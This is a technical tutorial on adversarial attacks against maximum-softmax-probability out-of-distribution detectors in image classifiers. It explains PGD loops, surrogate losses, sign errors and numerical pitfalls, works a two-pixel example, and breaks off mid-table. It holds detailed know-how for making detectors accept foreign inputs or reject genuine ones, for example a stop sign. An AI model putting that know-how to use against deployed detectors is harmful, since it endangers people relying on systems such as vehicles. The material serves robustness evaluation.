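# Attacks on maximum-softmax-probability out-of-distribution detectors, and how the attack changes with the detection score

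## Out-of-distribution detection and the maximum softmax probability

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a classifier's training data. An input that does is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). An image classifier assigns every image one of a fixed list of classes, so a classifier of handwritten digits will label a photograph of a horse as a digit, quite possibly with high probability. A detector is an extra step beside the classifier that flags OOD inputs, so that a person or a fallback routine can take over before anything acts on the label.

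Definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) vary. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, count an input as OOD when its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small value, and they note that other definitions exist. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, count an input as OOD when it belongs to a class that isn't on the classifier's list. A person can check the second condition by looking at the picture, but the answer isn't always clear. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, took 2,597 validation images that earlier annotators had failed to place in any class of ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Their own annotators agreed on a label outside those classes for only 655 images. They found a listed object in another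 962 and could not settle the remaining 980.

The simplest detector needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers z₁, …, zₖ, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the softmax probabilities, maxᵢ p(i | x). For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The probabilities are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the MSP is 0.665. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases the MSP to 0.936. Three equal logits would give an MSP of 0.333, the lowest possible with three classes.

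MSP is one example of a detection score S(x), a number that is higher for inputs that look more in-distribution. Given a threshold τ, the detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. It would accept the input above at τ = 0.6 but flag it at τ = 0.7.

### Two measures of a detector

Since every choice of τ trades one kind of error against the other, researchers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as τ varies. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.4. The ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector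 ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs more often than not, so swapping its answers would improve it.

FPR95 uses a single threshold τ, set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and measures the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better. AUROC and FPR95 can rank test sets differently by difficulty. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on one strong classifier and took the best result for each measure. Their own set of 655 OOD images gave an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 65.0%, while an older and larger set gave a slightly worse AUROC, 83.3%, but a much better FPR95, 48.2%. They point out that the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n) for n OOD images. That is about two points at n = 655, so a one-point gap between test sets of that size means very little.

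### The 2016 baseline, ten years on

MSP as a detector goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They argue that because softmax uses the exponential function, small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a lot, so a nearly uniform output is rare even for nonsense. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, the mean predicted probability was 91%. That number is useless as a measure of confidence, but real digits tended to score higher still, and detection depends only on how the scores rank.

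Their results, now of historical interest, show both parts of this. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC (%) | Mean MSP on OOD data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST | letters in printed typefaces | 85 | 92 |
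| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| newspaper text | weblog text | 61 | 93 |

The letters in the typeface row have a mean score of 92%, so at least a fifth of them must score above 0.9 and would pass a threshold of 0.9, even though that sounds strict. The weblog row comes from a part-of-speech tagger, and the baseline nearly fails there, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute to the similarity between weblog and newspaper prose. They also tried scoring inputs by the divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, and found that the AUROCs correlated highly with those of MSP. Inputs that give one class a high probability are therefore much the same as those whose output is far from uniform.

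They expected others to beat the baseline. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, a detector that also starts from softmax outputs, and claimed that it outperformed MSP "by a large margin". Still, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass", and *VOLTA* (2026) calls it the simplest and most widely used baseline.

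MSP is the standard reference point, but it did fairly poorly in the 2026 comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. MSP ranked in the lower part of the field on average, although no detector was best everywhere. This is partly because MSP also reacts to ordinary classification mistakes. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the comparison used only ID images that the network classified correctly, and 67.7% when it used only those the network got wrong. On the harder images of Rozumnyi and colleagues, MSP had an FPR95 between 70.5% and 85.8% across eight classifiers. The best alternative for each classifier had a slightly lower FPR95, such as 80.2% against 85.8% on the weakest classifier and 65.0% against 70.5% on one of the strongest.

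The ranking can reverse even without an attack. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) applied MSP to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The AUROC ranged from 87.9% to 94.6% on natural photographs, but from 29.9% to 40.5% on three collections of microscope images of tissue. An AUROC below 50% therefore does not by itself show that a detector was attacked, and any figure for an attacked detector should be reported with the figure for the same detector without the attack.

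One popular remedy changes the classifier and leaves the score alone. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images to training, the auxiliary outliers, and penalises the classifier for confident outputs on them. Training minimises

average over ID pairs (x, y) of −log p(y | x) + w · average over outliers x′ of −(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x′)

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, weighted by w, is the cross-entropy to uniform, which is smallest when all classes have the same probability. For the logits (2, 1, 0) it equals 1.408, above its minimum of log 3 ≈ 1.099, so training on an outlier with those logits would push the logits closer together. This training is meant to produce flat outputs even on OOD inputs that were not among the auxiliary outliers.

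### Small changes to the input

The inputs discussed so far have not been tampered with. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) notes that many OOD detectors, despite their growing sophistication, remain vulnerable to deliberate changes. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x that should be too small to alter what the picture shows. This is usually enforced with a perturbation budget ε. No pixel value may change by more than ε, and x + δ must remain a valid image. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255 and are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour channel of each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels.

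Within that budget the attacker searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). Let L be any differentiable quantity that the attacker wants to increase. PGD starts from some δ₀ inside the budget, often a random one, and repeats

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δₜ)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase L. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient takes a step of the same size α, however little it affects L. The projection Π then clips δ to the range from −ε to ε and the image to valid pixel values. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel that starts unperturbed and always moves the same way reaches the limit of that range after four steps and stays there. To decrease L, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. L is the only part of the update that depends on the detector, and choosing it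 is most of the difficulty.

PGD finds a good perturbation, but not necessarily the best one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that finding the exact worst case would require checking every permitted perturbation, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the detector's worst-case error. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail just because it was a bad attack.

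Chen and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute ∇ₓ L exactly. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. They can estimate the gradient from many queries, or run PGD on a different network and hope that the perturbation transfers.

### Two errors to aim for

A detector can fail in two ways, and an attacker can aim for either. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, name the attacks by what goes in and what the detector makes of it:

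- OOD→ID attack: for an OOD input x, find δ within the budget such that S(x + δ) ≥ τ.
- ID→OOD attack: for an ID input x, find δ within the budget such that S(x + δ) < τ.

Chen and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a car that recognises traffic signs. The detector should flag a mailbox because it is not a sign. An OOD→ID attack makes the detector accept the mailbox, so the classifier must assign it to one of its classes. If it picks "stop sign", the car responds to a sign that isn't there. An ID→OOD attack on a real stop sign makes the detector reject the sign, and the car fails to stop.

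Which of these errors is more dangerous depends on what the car does with a rejected input. If it ignores whatever the detector flags, the rejected stop sign is the dangerous case. If it slows down, the same attack is a nuisance, and the OOD→ID attack is more worrying because it keeps the car from slowing down when it should. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of fog over the road, an OOD input at which a car should reduce speed. Earlier work had concentrated on perturbed OOD inputs, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider perturbed ID inputs as well.

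Neither attack has to change the predicted class, whereas a classic adversarial attack on a classifier tries to make the label wrong. Suppose τ = 0.7 and the classifier gives a clean image of a stop sign a probability of 0.99 for "stop sign". A perturbation that lowers this to 0.5 doesn't change the label if no other class overtakes it, but the detector rejects the image because 0.5 is below τ.

An OOD→ID attack raises the scores of OOD inputs and an ID→OOD attack lowers the scores of ID inputs, so both reduce the AUROC. An attacker who perturbs both groups narrows the gap between their scores from both sides, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe as effectively doubling the budget. If the evaluator sets the FPR95 threshold τ on attacked ID inputs, τ drops and more OOD inputs pass, even though the attacker never perturbed them.

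The attack type is which of these two errors the attacker wants. The attack direction is where the perturbation moves the input, and it comes from the gradient of L. Against MSP, an OOD→ID attack moves the input towards a peaked softmax output and an ID→OOD attack moves it towards a flat one. If the detector instead uses a score that measures distance between internal features, "OOD→ID" still means the same error, but a step that sharpens the softmax output may barely change that distance. The attack therefore has to change with the detector, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues also stress.

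Perturbations that raise softmax confidence can also be used for detection. ODIN slightly perturbs every input image to raise its softmax confidence before computing the score. An OOD→ID attack on MSP also raises confidence, but in ODIN the defender applies the perturbation to both ID and OOD inputs to separate the two groups better.

Krumpl and colleagues define scores that are higher for ID inputs, while Botschen and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues define scores that are higher for OOD inputs. An OOD→ID attack must therefore raise the score under the first convention and lower it under the second. An evaluator who borrows a loss without checking its sign can push OOD inputs further into the rejected region, which makes the detector look more robust than it is.

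## Building the attack step by step

An attack on MSP is a loop that runs the image through the classifier, computes a gradient, and changes the pixels slightly. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* describes the ideal result as the lowest possible detection score for an ID input and the highest possible one for an OOD input, within the budget. PGD only approximates this result, and how well it does so depends on small details of the loop, especially its signs.

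### The loop

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the attack as pseudocode. With x₀, x₁, x₂, … as the successive versions of an image x, it runs like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of x. The result is x₀.
2. Run xₜ through the classifier to get the logits.
3. Compute the loss L(xₜ) from the logits, using the formula for the chosen attack type.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels.
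5. Add α to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
6. Clip every pixel value to within ε of its original value, then to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.
7. Go back to the forward pass, N times in all.

The loop doesn't use the true class, which a standard attack on a classifier needs in order to maximise the classification loss for the correct label. The attacker only has to know whether x is ID or OOD, since that determines the formula for L. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) states the same requirement for attacks on OOD detection. This requirement is easy to meet, because an evaluator knows which dataset each image came from, and an attacker with a picture of a mailbox knows that it isn't a traffic sign.

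The random start moves the attack away from points where the gradient is zero. For example, if the classifier gives every class exactly the same probability, no pixel would move without a random start. Chen and colleagues draw the start from the set of permitted perturbations, which they define to keep the image valid. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't clip the noise, so the first forward pass may run on an image with pixel values below 0 or above 1. The clipping at the end of the first step brings these values back into range, and after 40 steps the difference should hardly matter.

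The loss measures how peaked the softmax output is. MSP reaches its maximum of 1 when one class has all the probability and its minimum of 1/K when all K classes share it equally, so an OOD→ID attack needs a peaked output and an ID→OOD attack needs a flat one. Several formulas can measure this, and they all rank these two extremes as the most and least peaked, but they rank some of the outputs in between differently.

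Backpropagation supplies the gradient, just as it does in training. The difference is that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Using only the sign of the gradient suits an attack that limits the change to each pixel value separately. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations mainly because of their linear nature. If an exactly linear function has weight wⱼ on pixel value j, and no pixel value may change by more than ε, the output can rise by at most ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ|. Moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign achieves this maximum. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the output can rise by about 96 times the average |wⱼ|, even though no single change is easy to see.

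For a linear function, one step of size ε would be enough. A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the strongest attack that uses only this local gradient information.

Together, the steps must be large enough to cover the permitted range. Chen and colleagues use ten steps of 1/255 with a budget of 1/255, so a pixel value can cross the whole range in two steps. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.5/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel value needs 32 of the 40 steps to cross the range. They also varied the number of steps while keeping the total distance fixed. Averaged over their OOD datasets, the AUROC under an OOD→ID attack was 80.15% with five steps, 79.59% with 40 and 79.56% with 120. They measured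 this on a model they had trained to resist such attacks, so five steps may not be enough for an ordinary network.

The two clips enforce different limits. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a pixel value of 0.98 can fall to 0.949 but rise only to 1. The black background of a handwritten digit has value 0, so it can only get brighter. Chen and colleagues write a single projection onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits. The two clips give the same result as this projection because both limits apply to each pixel value separately.

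Applying the perturbation budget on the wrong scale can also weaken the attack. Classifiers usually receive normalised images, in which each colour channel has been shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Lyons Keenan and colleagues undo this before attacking, perturb and clip the image on the scale from 0 to 1, and normalise it again for the detector. If an evaluator instead applies ε = 8/255 to normalised values, and the channel's original standard deviation was 0.25, the attack can change the real pixel values by only 2/255, a quarter of the stated budget. Clipping normalised values to [0, 1] would also be wrong, since they are often negative.

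### Two algorithms with opposite signs

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues subtracts the step to descend its loss, while that of Lyons Keenan and colleagues adds the step to ascend its loss. The losses have opposite signs, so both algorithms move the image in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues use different losses for ID and OOD inputs. For an ID input, the loss is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is smallest when the output is flat, so reducing it flattens the output. For an OOD input, the loss is the entropy of the softmax output, −Σᵢ p(i | x) log p(i | x). Entropy is largest when the output is flat and zero when one class has all the probability, so reducing it makes the output more peaked.

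Lyons Keenan and colleagues use one quantity for both attack types:

A(x) = (1/K) Σₖ zₖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The log-probability of class k is its logit zₖ minus that same log-sum, so A is the average log-probability over the classes. This is the negative of the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. The loop increases the loss, which is −A for an OOD→ID attack and A for an ID→OOD attack.

| Attack type | Loss when the step is subtracted | Loss when the step is added | Effect on the output |
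|---|---|---|---|
| OOD→ID | entropy | cross-entropy to uniform | more peaked |
| ID→OOD | cross-entropy to uniform | minus the cross-entropy to uniform | flatter |

The loss and the sign of the step have to match. The table has the cross-entropy to uniform in both columns, for opposite attack types, so copying it from one algorithm into the loop of the other runs the attack backwards. The sign can also differ between attacks by the same researchers. Chen and colleagues subtract the step in their softmax attack but add it in their attack on a distance-based detector.

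*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) covers a related problem, attacks on a model's uncertainty estimate. It uses a single objective with a factor γ, which is 1 when the attacker wants the model overconfident and −1 when the attacker wants it underconfident. This is convenient to program because only γ depends on the attack type.

The formula for A is also easy to misread, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues use z for the logits in the pseudocode but for the softmax output in the main text. The formula gives the average log-probability only if z is the logits. If an evaluator uses softmax probabilities for three classes instead, the result lies between −1.218 and −1.099 however confident the classifier is, and its gradient may not have the same signs as the gradient computed from logits.

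### Confidence can change while the class stays the same

None of these losses targets a particular class, so an OOD→ID attack usually makes the output more peaked by strengthening the class that already scores highest. This gets past the detector but gives the attacker no control over the label. An attacker who wants the mailbox to pass as a stop sign, rather than just any sign, would have to raise the probability of that class specifically.

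An ID→OOD attack reduces the top class's lead, and it can often stop before the lead disappears. When the top two classes have equal probability, the MSP is at most 1/2. If the threshold is above 1/2, an image moving from one class to another is therefore rejected before its label changes, and the attack has succeeded. With a lower threshold, the label can change before the image is rejected. For example, an output of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) is on the boundary between two classes but still passes a threshold of 0.4.

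*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions by moving those inputs towards the decision boundary, and raises its confidence in incorrect predictions by moving those inputs away from it. The attack therefore separates inputs by whether the classifier gets them right, not by whether they are ID or OOD. It uses the sign of the gradient of the softmax score to take one step, then checks the predicted label. If the label has changed, the attack retries with a smaller step. Accuracy therefore stays the same, but at the largest perturbation tested on EfficientNet, an image classifier, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

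They point out that a company monitoring its model's accuracy would see nothing unusual. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* likewise keeps the labels fixed so that a user won't notice the attack, and *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that severely distort confidence in both directions without changing accuracy. Accuracy hardly applies to an OOD→ID attack, because none of the available labels is correct. Stealth matters more in an ID→OOD attack, where the classifier still labels the stop sign correctly but the detector discards the answer.

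Conversely, an attack can change the predicted class without lowering the confidence. Chen and colleagues ran an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 on two classifiers, then tested the attacked images on an MSP detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The detector flagged 10.75% of the attacked images for CIFAR-10 and only 0.06% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 rate is far below the 5% of ordinary ID inputs that the threshold rejects. The attack probably moved the images so far into the region of a wrong class that the classifier became confident again. Chen and colleagues think the detector is right to accept these images, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Whether or not they are right, a classifier's accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how its detector would perform.

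### An example with two pixels

The whole attack can be followed by hand on a classifier with two pixels, a and b, and two classes with logits s and −s, where

s = 3a − 2b

The first class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2s)), which is also the MSP whenever s is positive. Let the threshold be 0.8, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.693, and let ε = 0.1.

An OOD input at (0.5, 0.6) has s = 0.3 and an MSP of 0.646, so the detector correctly flags it. The mean of the two logits is zero, so the cross-entropy to uniform is log(exp(s) + exp(−s)), which grows as s moves away from zero. Since s is positive, the OOD→ID attack should raise it. The gradient is positive for a and negative for b, so each step raises a and lowers b. Suppose the random start changes a by −0.04 and b by +0.06, and the step size is 0.05:

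| Step | a | b | s | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.832 |

The third step would take a to 0.61, and clipping brings it back to 0.60. The fourth would take b to 0.46, below its range of 0.50 to 0.70, so clipping raises it to 0.50. The input ends at (0.6, 0.5), the best point within the budget. Its MSP there is 0.832, so the detector now accepts it.

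An ID input at (0.7, 0.5) has s = 1.1 and an MSP of 0.900, so the detector accepts it. The ID→OOD attack lowers a and raises b, moving the input to (0.6, 0.6), where s = 0.6 and the MSP is 0.769, so the detector rejects it. Both decisions have flipped, but s stayed positive, so the classifier predicted the first class throughout.

The ranking has also reversed. The ID input scored higher before the attacks, 0.900 against 0.646, and now scores lower, 0.769 against 0.832, so the AUROC on this one pair falls from 100% to 0%. This reversal requires both attacks. If the attacker perturbs only the OOD input, its score of 0.832 passes the threshold but stays below the ID input's 0.900. The AUROC is then still 100%, so an evaluator who looks only at AUROC would miss the error.

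In the example, attacking both inputs closes the gap between them as much as doubling the budget for one. The two inputs start 0.8 apart in s, and changing both pixels by ε moves s by at most 5ε. If both inputs are attacked, their s values become equal at ε = 0.08, where each has an MSP of 0.802. If only one is attacked, it needs ε = 0.16 to match the other.

The OOD→ID attack can also fail here if the random start is unlucky. For example, at (0.42, 0.68), s = −0.10 and the second class is slightly ahead. The loss depends only on how peaked the output is, so the attack strengthens the second class. It ends at (0.4, 0.7) with an MSP of 0.599, and the detector flags the input. One random start in twelve fails this way, even though a successful perturbation always exists. Running the attack from several starts and keeping the highest score solves the problem in this example. *Towards Deep Learning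 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports strong evidence that gradient methods reliably solve the optimisation problem in attacks on classifiers. That evidence is weaker support for the OOD→ID attack, because its loss can have a separate peak for every class.

A sign error does more harm than an unlucky start. Suppose the losses are written for gradient ascent, but the step is subtracted by mistake. Starting from the unperturbed inputs with a step size of 0.05, the OOD input's MSP eventually alternates between 0.525 and 0.599, while the ID input's MSP rises to 0.961. The detector gets both inputs right, by a wider margin than before the attack. If the AUROC over a whole test set is higher with the attack than without it, there is good reason to check the signs.

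## Which loss the attacker should optimise

An attacker who wants to change MSP can use its logarithm as the loss. Chen et al. and Lyons Keenan et al. instead use the entropy and the cross-entropy to uniform as surrogate losses, which are differentiable quantities that stand in for the detection score. With two classes the choice makes little difference, because all three losses depend only on the larger probability and rank every output the same way. With three or more classes they can rank outputs differently, sometimes so differently that an attack moves the image in the wrong direction.

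### Three gradients

Let m be the class with the highest probability, pⱼ the probability of class j, H the entropy and K the number of classes. The three losses are

log-MSP = log pₘ = zₘ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

entropy H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

cross-entropy to uniform = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − (1/K) Σᵢ zᵢ

The derivative of log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ, which gives the gradients of the first and third losses immediately. For the entropy, the derivative of pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise, so

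∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, and the expression reduces to −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H).

| Loss | Gradient with respect to zⱼ | OOD→ID attack | ID→OOD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-MSP | (1 if j = m, else 0) − pⱼ | increase | decrease |
| entropy | −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H) | decrease | increase |
| cross-entropy to uniform | pⱼ − 1/K | increase | decrease |

The gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum over classes of ∂L/∂zⱼ times ∇ₓ zⱼ. The network determines ∇ₓ zⱼ, so the loss contributes only the K weights ∂L/∂zⱼ, one per class. PGD takes the sign of the sum, so multiplying all K weights by the same positive number leaves the step unchanged. For example, the gradient of MSP is pₘ times the gradient of log-MSP, so an attack on either takes the same steps. In exact arithmetic, a small gradient does not weaken the attack as long as the weights keep the right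 proportions. In practice, rounding can weaken it, and the three losses also weight the classes differently.

### Saturated and uniform outputs

The next table shows the gradients of the three losses at a nearly saturated output, where one class has almost all the probability, and at a nearly uniform one. It uses negative entropy so that increasing any of the losses makes the output more peaked.

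| Logits | log-MSP | Minus entropy | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (0.0067, −0.0067, −0.00005) | (0.0337, −0.0332, −0.0004) | (0.660, −0.327, −0.333) |
| (0.03, 0.02, 0) | (0.662, −0.334, −0.328) | (0.0045, 0.0011, −0.0055) | (0.0044, 0.0011, −0.0055) |

Entropy behaves like log-MSP when the output is saturated and like the cross-entropy to uniform when it is uniform. Its gradient is small in both cases.

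Saturated outputs matter most for ID→OOD attacks, because an ordinary classifier gives many ID images a maximum probability close to 1. Suppose the logits are (20, 0, 0) and the softmax is computed in 32-bit precision. The two smaller probabilities are about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the largest rounds to exactly 1. The correct log-MSP gradient has a positive entry for the top class that balances two negative ones, but the computed entry for the top class is 1 − 1 = 0. An ID→OOD attack then pushes the other two logits up without pushing the first down. The rounded gradient also wrongly implies that raising all three logits by the same amount would lower the MSP, when this would leave every probability unchanged.

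This begins when the top logit leads by about 17. At a lead of about 104, the small probabilities also underflow to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack stops. With 16-bit numbers, the corresponding leads are about 8 and 17. Entropy has a similar problem, but the gradient of the cross-entropy to uniform at (20, 0, 0) is still (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), which favours this loss for ID→OOD attacks.

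The advantage at (20, 0, 0) is purely numerical. In exact arithmetic, all three gradients at that point are proportional to (2, −1, −1), so all three attacks would take the same step. At (10, 5, 0) the proportions differ, and log-MSP can be the better loss. Its gradient puts nearly all of its negative weight on the runner-up, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy to uniform puts about half on a class with a probability of 0.00005. If the detector's threshold is above 1/2, an ID→OOD attack succeeds as soon as the runner-up comes close enough to the top class, so raising the third class may be unnecessary.

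A small change to log-MSP avoids the rounding problem without changing the proportions. The attacker can use the log-odds of the top class,

log( pₘ / (1 − pₘ) ) = zₘ − log Σ_{j≠m} exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the log-odds, log(pₘ/(1 − pₘ)), with respect to the logits is 1 for the top class and −pⱼ/(1 − pₘ) for every other class. This is the log-MSP gradient divided by 1 − pₘ, so in exact arithmetic PGD takes the same steps with either loss. At logits (20, 0, 0), the gradient computed from the logits is (1, −0.5, −0.5), so the top-class entry no longer rounds to zero. The log-odds rank all outputs exactly as MSP does. These results are derived here, and none of the published attacks compared below uses this loss.

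Uniform outputs matter most for OOD→ID attacks, particularly against a classifier trained with outlier exposure, because that training flattens the output on unfamiliar images. When all probabilities equal 1/K, pⱼ − 1/K is zero for every class, and log pⱼ + H is also zero because log pⱼ = −log K and H = log K. The log-MSP gradient is 1 − 1/K for the class chosen as m and −1/K for the rest. This favours log-MSP for OOD→ID attacks, since it can start from a uniform output, where the other two losses have zero gradient.

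A random start usually moves the image off an exactly uniform output, but near that output the two losses still change the logits in different proportions. At logits (0.03, 0.02, 0), increasing the cross-entropy to uniform raises the first two logits, because both are above average, while increasing log-MSP raises the first and lowers the second. With many classes, the cross-entropy to uniform starts by raising every logit above the mean, although only one class can end up with most of the probability.

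No choice of loss can help if the logits don't change with the pixels, because ∇ₓ zⱼ is then zero for every class, and so is any weighted sum of these gradients. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) encountered this on OOD images in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*.

### Ties for the top class

The log-MSP gradient formula holds only when a single class has the highest probability. If several classes tie, the maximum is not differentiable and the computed gradient depends on the software. Some routines assign the whole gradient to one of the tied classes, while others split it equally. At a uniform output, an equal split averages (1 if j = m, else 0) − 1/K over every possible m, which gives exactly zero. Log-MSP then loses its advantage in the case where it should help.

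Bitterwolf and colleagues write the log-confidence as a maximum over classes, which suggests a more reliable method. The attacker can maximise log pₖ separately for each class k and keep the resulting image with the highest MSP. This avoids having to break ties between classes, but the amount of computation grows with the number of classes, K.

For logits (4, 4, −10), the first two probabilities are almost exactly 0.5 and the third is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. To raise MSP, an OOD→ID attack has to separate the first two classes. Log-MSP does this if the software breaks the tie by picking one of them, since its gradient is then (0.5, −0.5, 0) to several decimal places. The entropy gradient is almost zero. The cross-entropy to uniform has a large gradient, (0.167, 0.167, −0.333), but following it raises the first two logits equally and lowers the third, which increases the loss and leaves MSP at 0.5.

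An ID→OOD attack needs the opposite treatment of ties. If the output is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and the threshold is 0.4, the attack has to lower both leading probabilities. If the software picks the first class, a step that decreases log-MSP lowers the first logit and raises the second, which then becomes the top class. The next step does the reverse, so the attack can make little progress. Splitting the gradient equally between the two classes gives (0.05, 0.05, −0.10), and a step against it lowers both leading logits and raises the third. The cross-entropy to uniform has a gradient in the same proportions, so it handles this tie without a special rule. Ties don't matter when the threshold is above 1/2, because no tied image can pass.

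### Losses that rank outputs differently

Rounding and ties cause problems when computing the gradient. Even with a perfect optimiser, a surrogate loss can also fail if it ranks outputs with a lower MSP as more peaked.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, −10) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.36 |
| (1.1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.18 | 2.70 |

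The cross-entropy to uniform is highest for the first output, even though the last has almost twice its MSP. The loss averages −log pᵢ over all classes, so a single tiny probability can dominate it. Lowering the third logit from −10 to −100 would raise the loss from 5.36 to 35.36 without visibly changing the MSP. An attacker who maximises this loss may therefore make an unlikely class even less likely instead of raising the MSP.

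Entropy ranks the first and last outputs correctly but reverses the first two. It is 0.69 for (4, 4, −10) and 0.95 for (1.1, 0, 0), so it treats (4, 4, −10) as more peaked even though that output has the lower MSP. This happens because entropy, unlike MSP, depends on how the classes below the top share their probability. The entropy gap can be much larger with 1,000 classes. If one class has probability 0.7 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.68, but if two classes have probability 0.5 each, it is only 0.69.

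A sufficiently low entropy guarantees a high MSP. The entropy H is the average of −log pᵢ weighted by pᵢ, and no −log pᵢ is smaller than −log pₘ, where pₘ is the MSP. H is therefore at least −log pₘ, so MSP ≥ exp(−H). An OOD→ID attack that reduces the entropy to 0.223 reaches an MSP of at least 0.8. With three or more classes, no value of the cross-entropy to uniform gives a comparable guarantee, because this loss can grow without limit while two classes stay tied near 0.5.

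For the ID→OOD attack, however, a low enough cross-entropy to uniform guarantees a low MSP. For a fixed MSP, this loss is smallest when the remaining classes are equally likely. With three classes and an MSP of 0.8, the minimum is −(log 0.8 + 2 log 0.1)/3 = 1.609, so any loss below 1.609 means the MSP is below 0.8. This is a second reason to use the cross-entropy to uniform for ID→OOD attacks rather than OOD→ID attacks, and it doesn't depend on rounding.

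The guarantee applies only if the attack can get the loss that low within the perturbation budget. While the loss is above that level, lowering it can raise the MSP. For example, suppose the attacker controls one number u between −1 and 1, and the logits are (2 + u, 1, −4 + 3u).

| u | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1, −7) | 0.500 | 0.695 | 3.36 |
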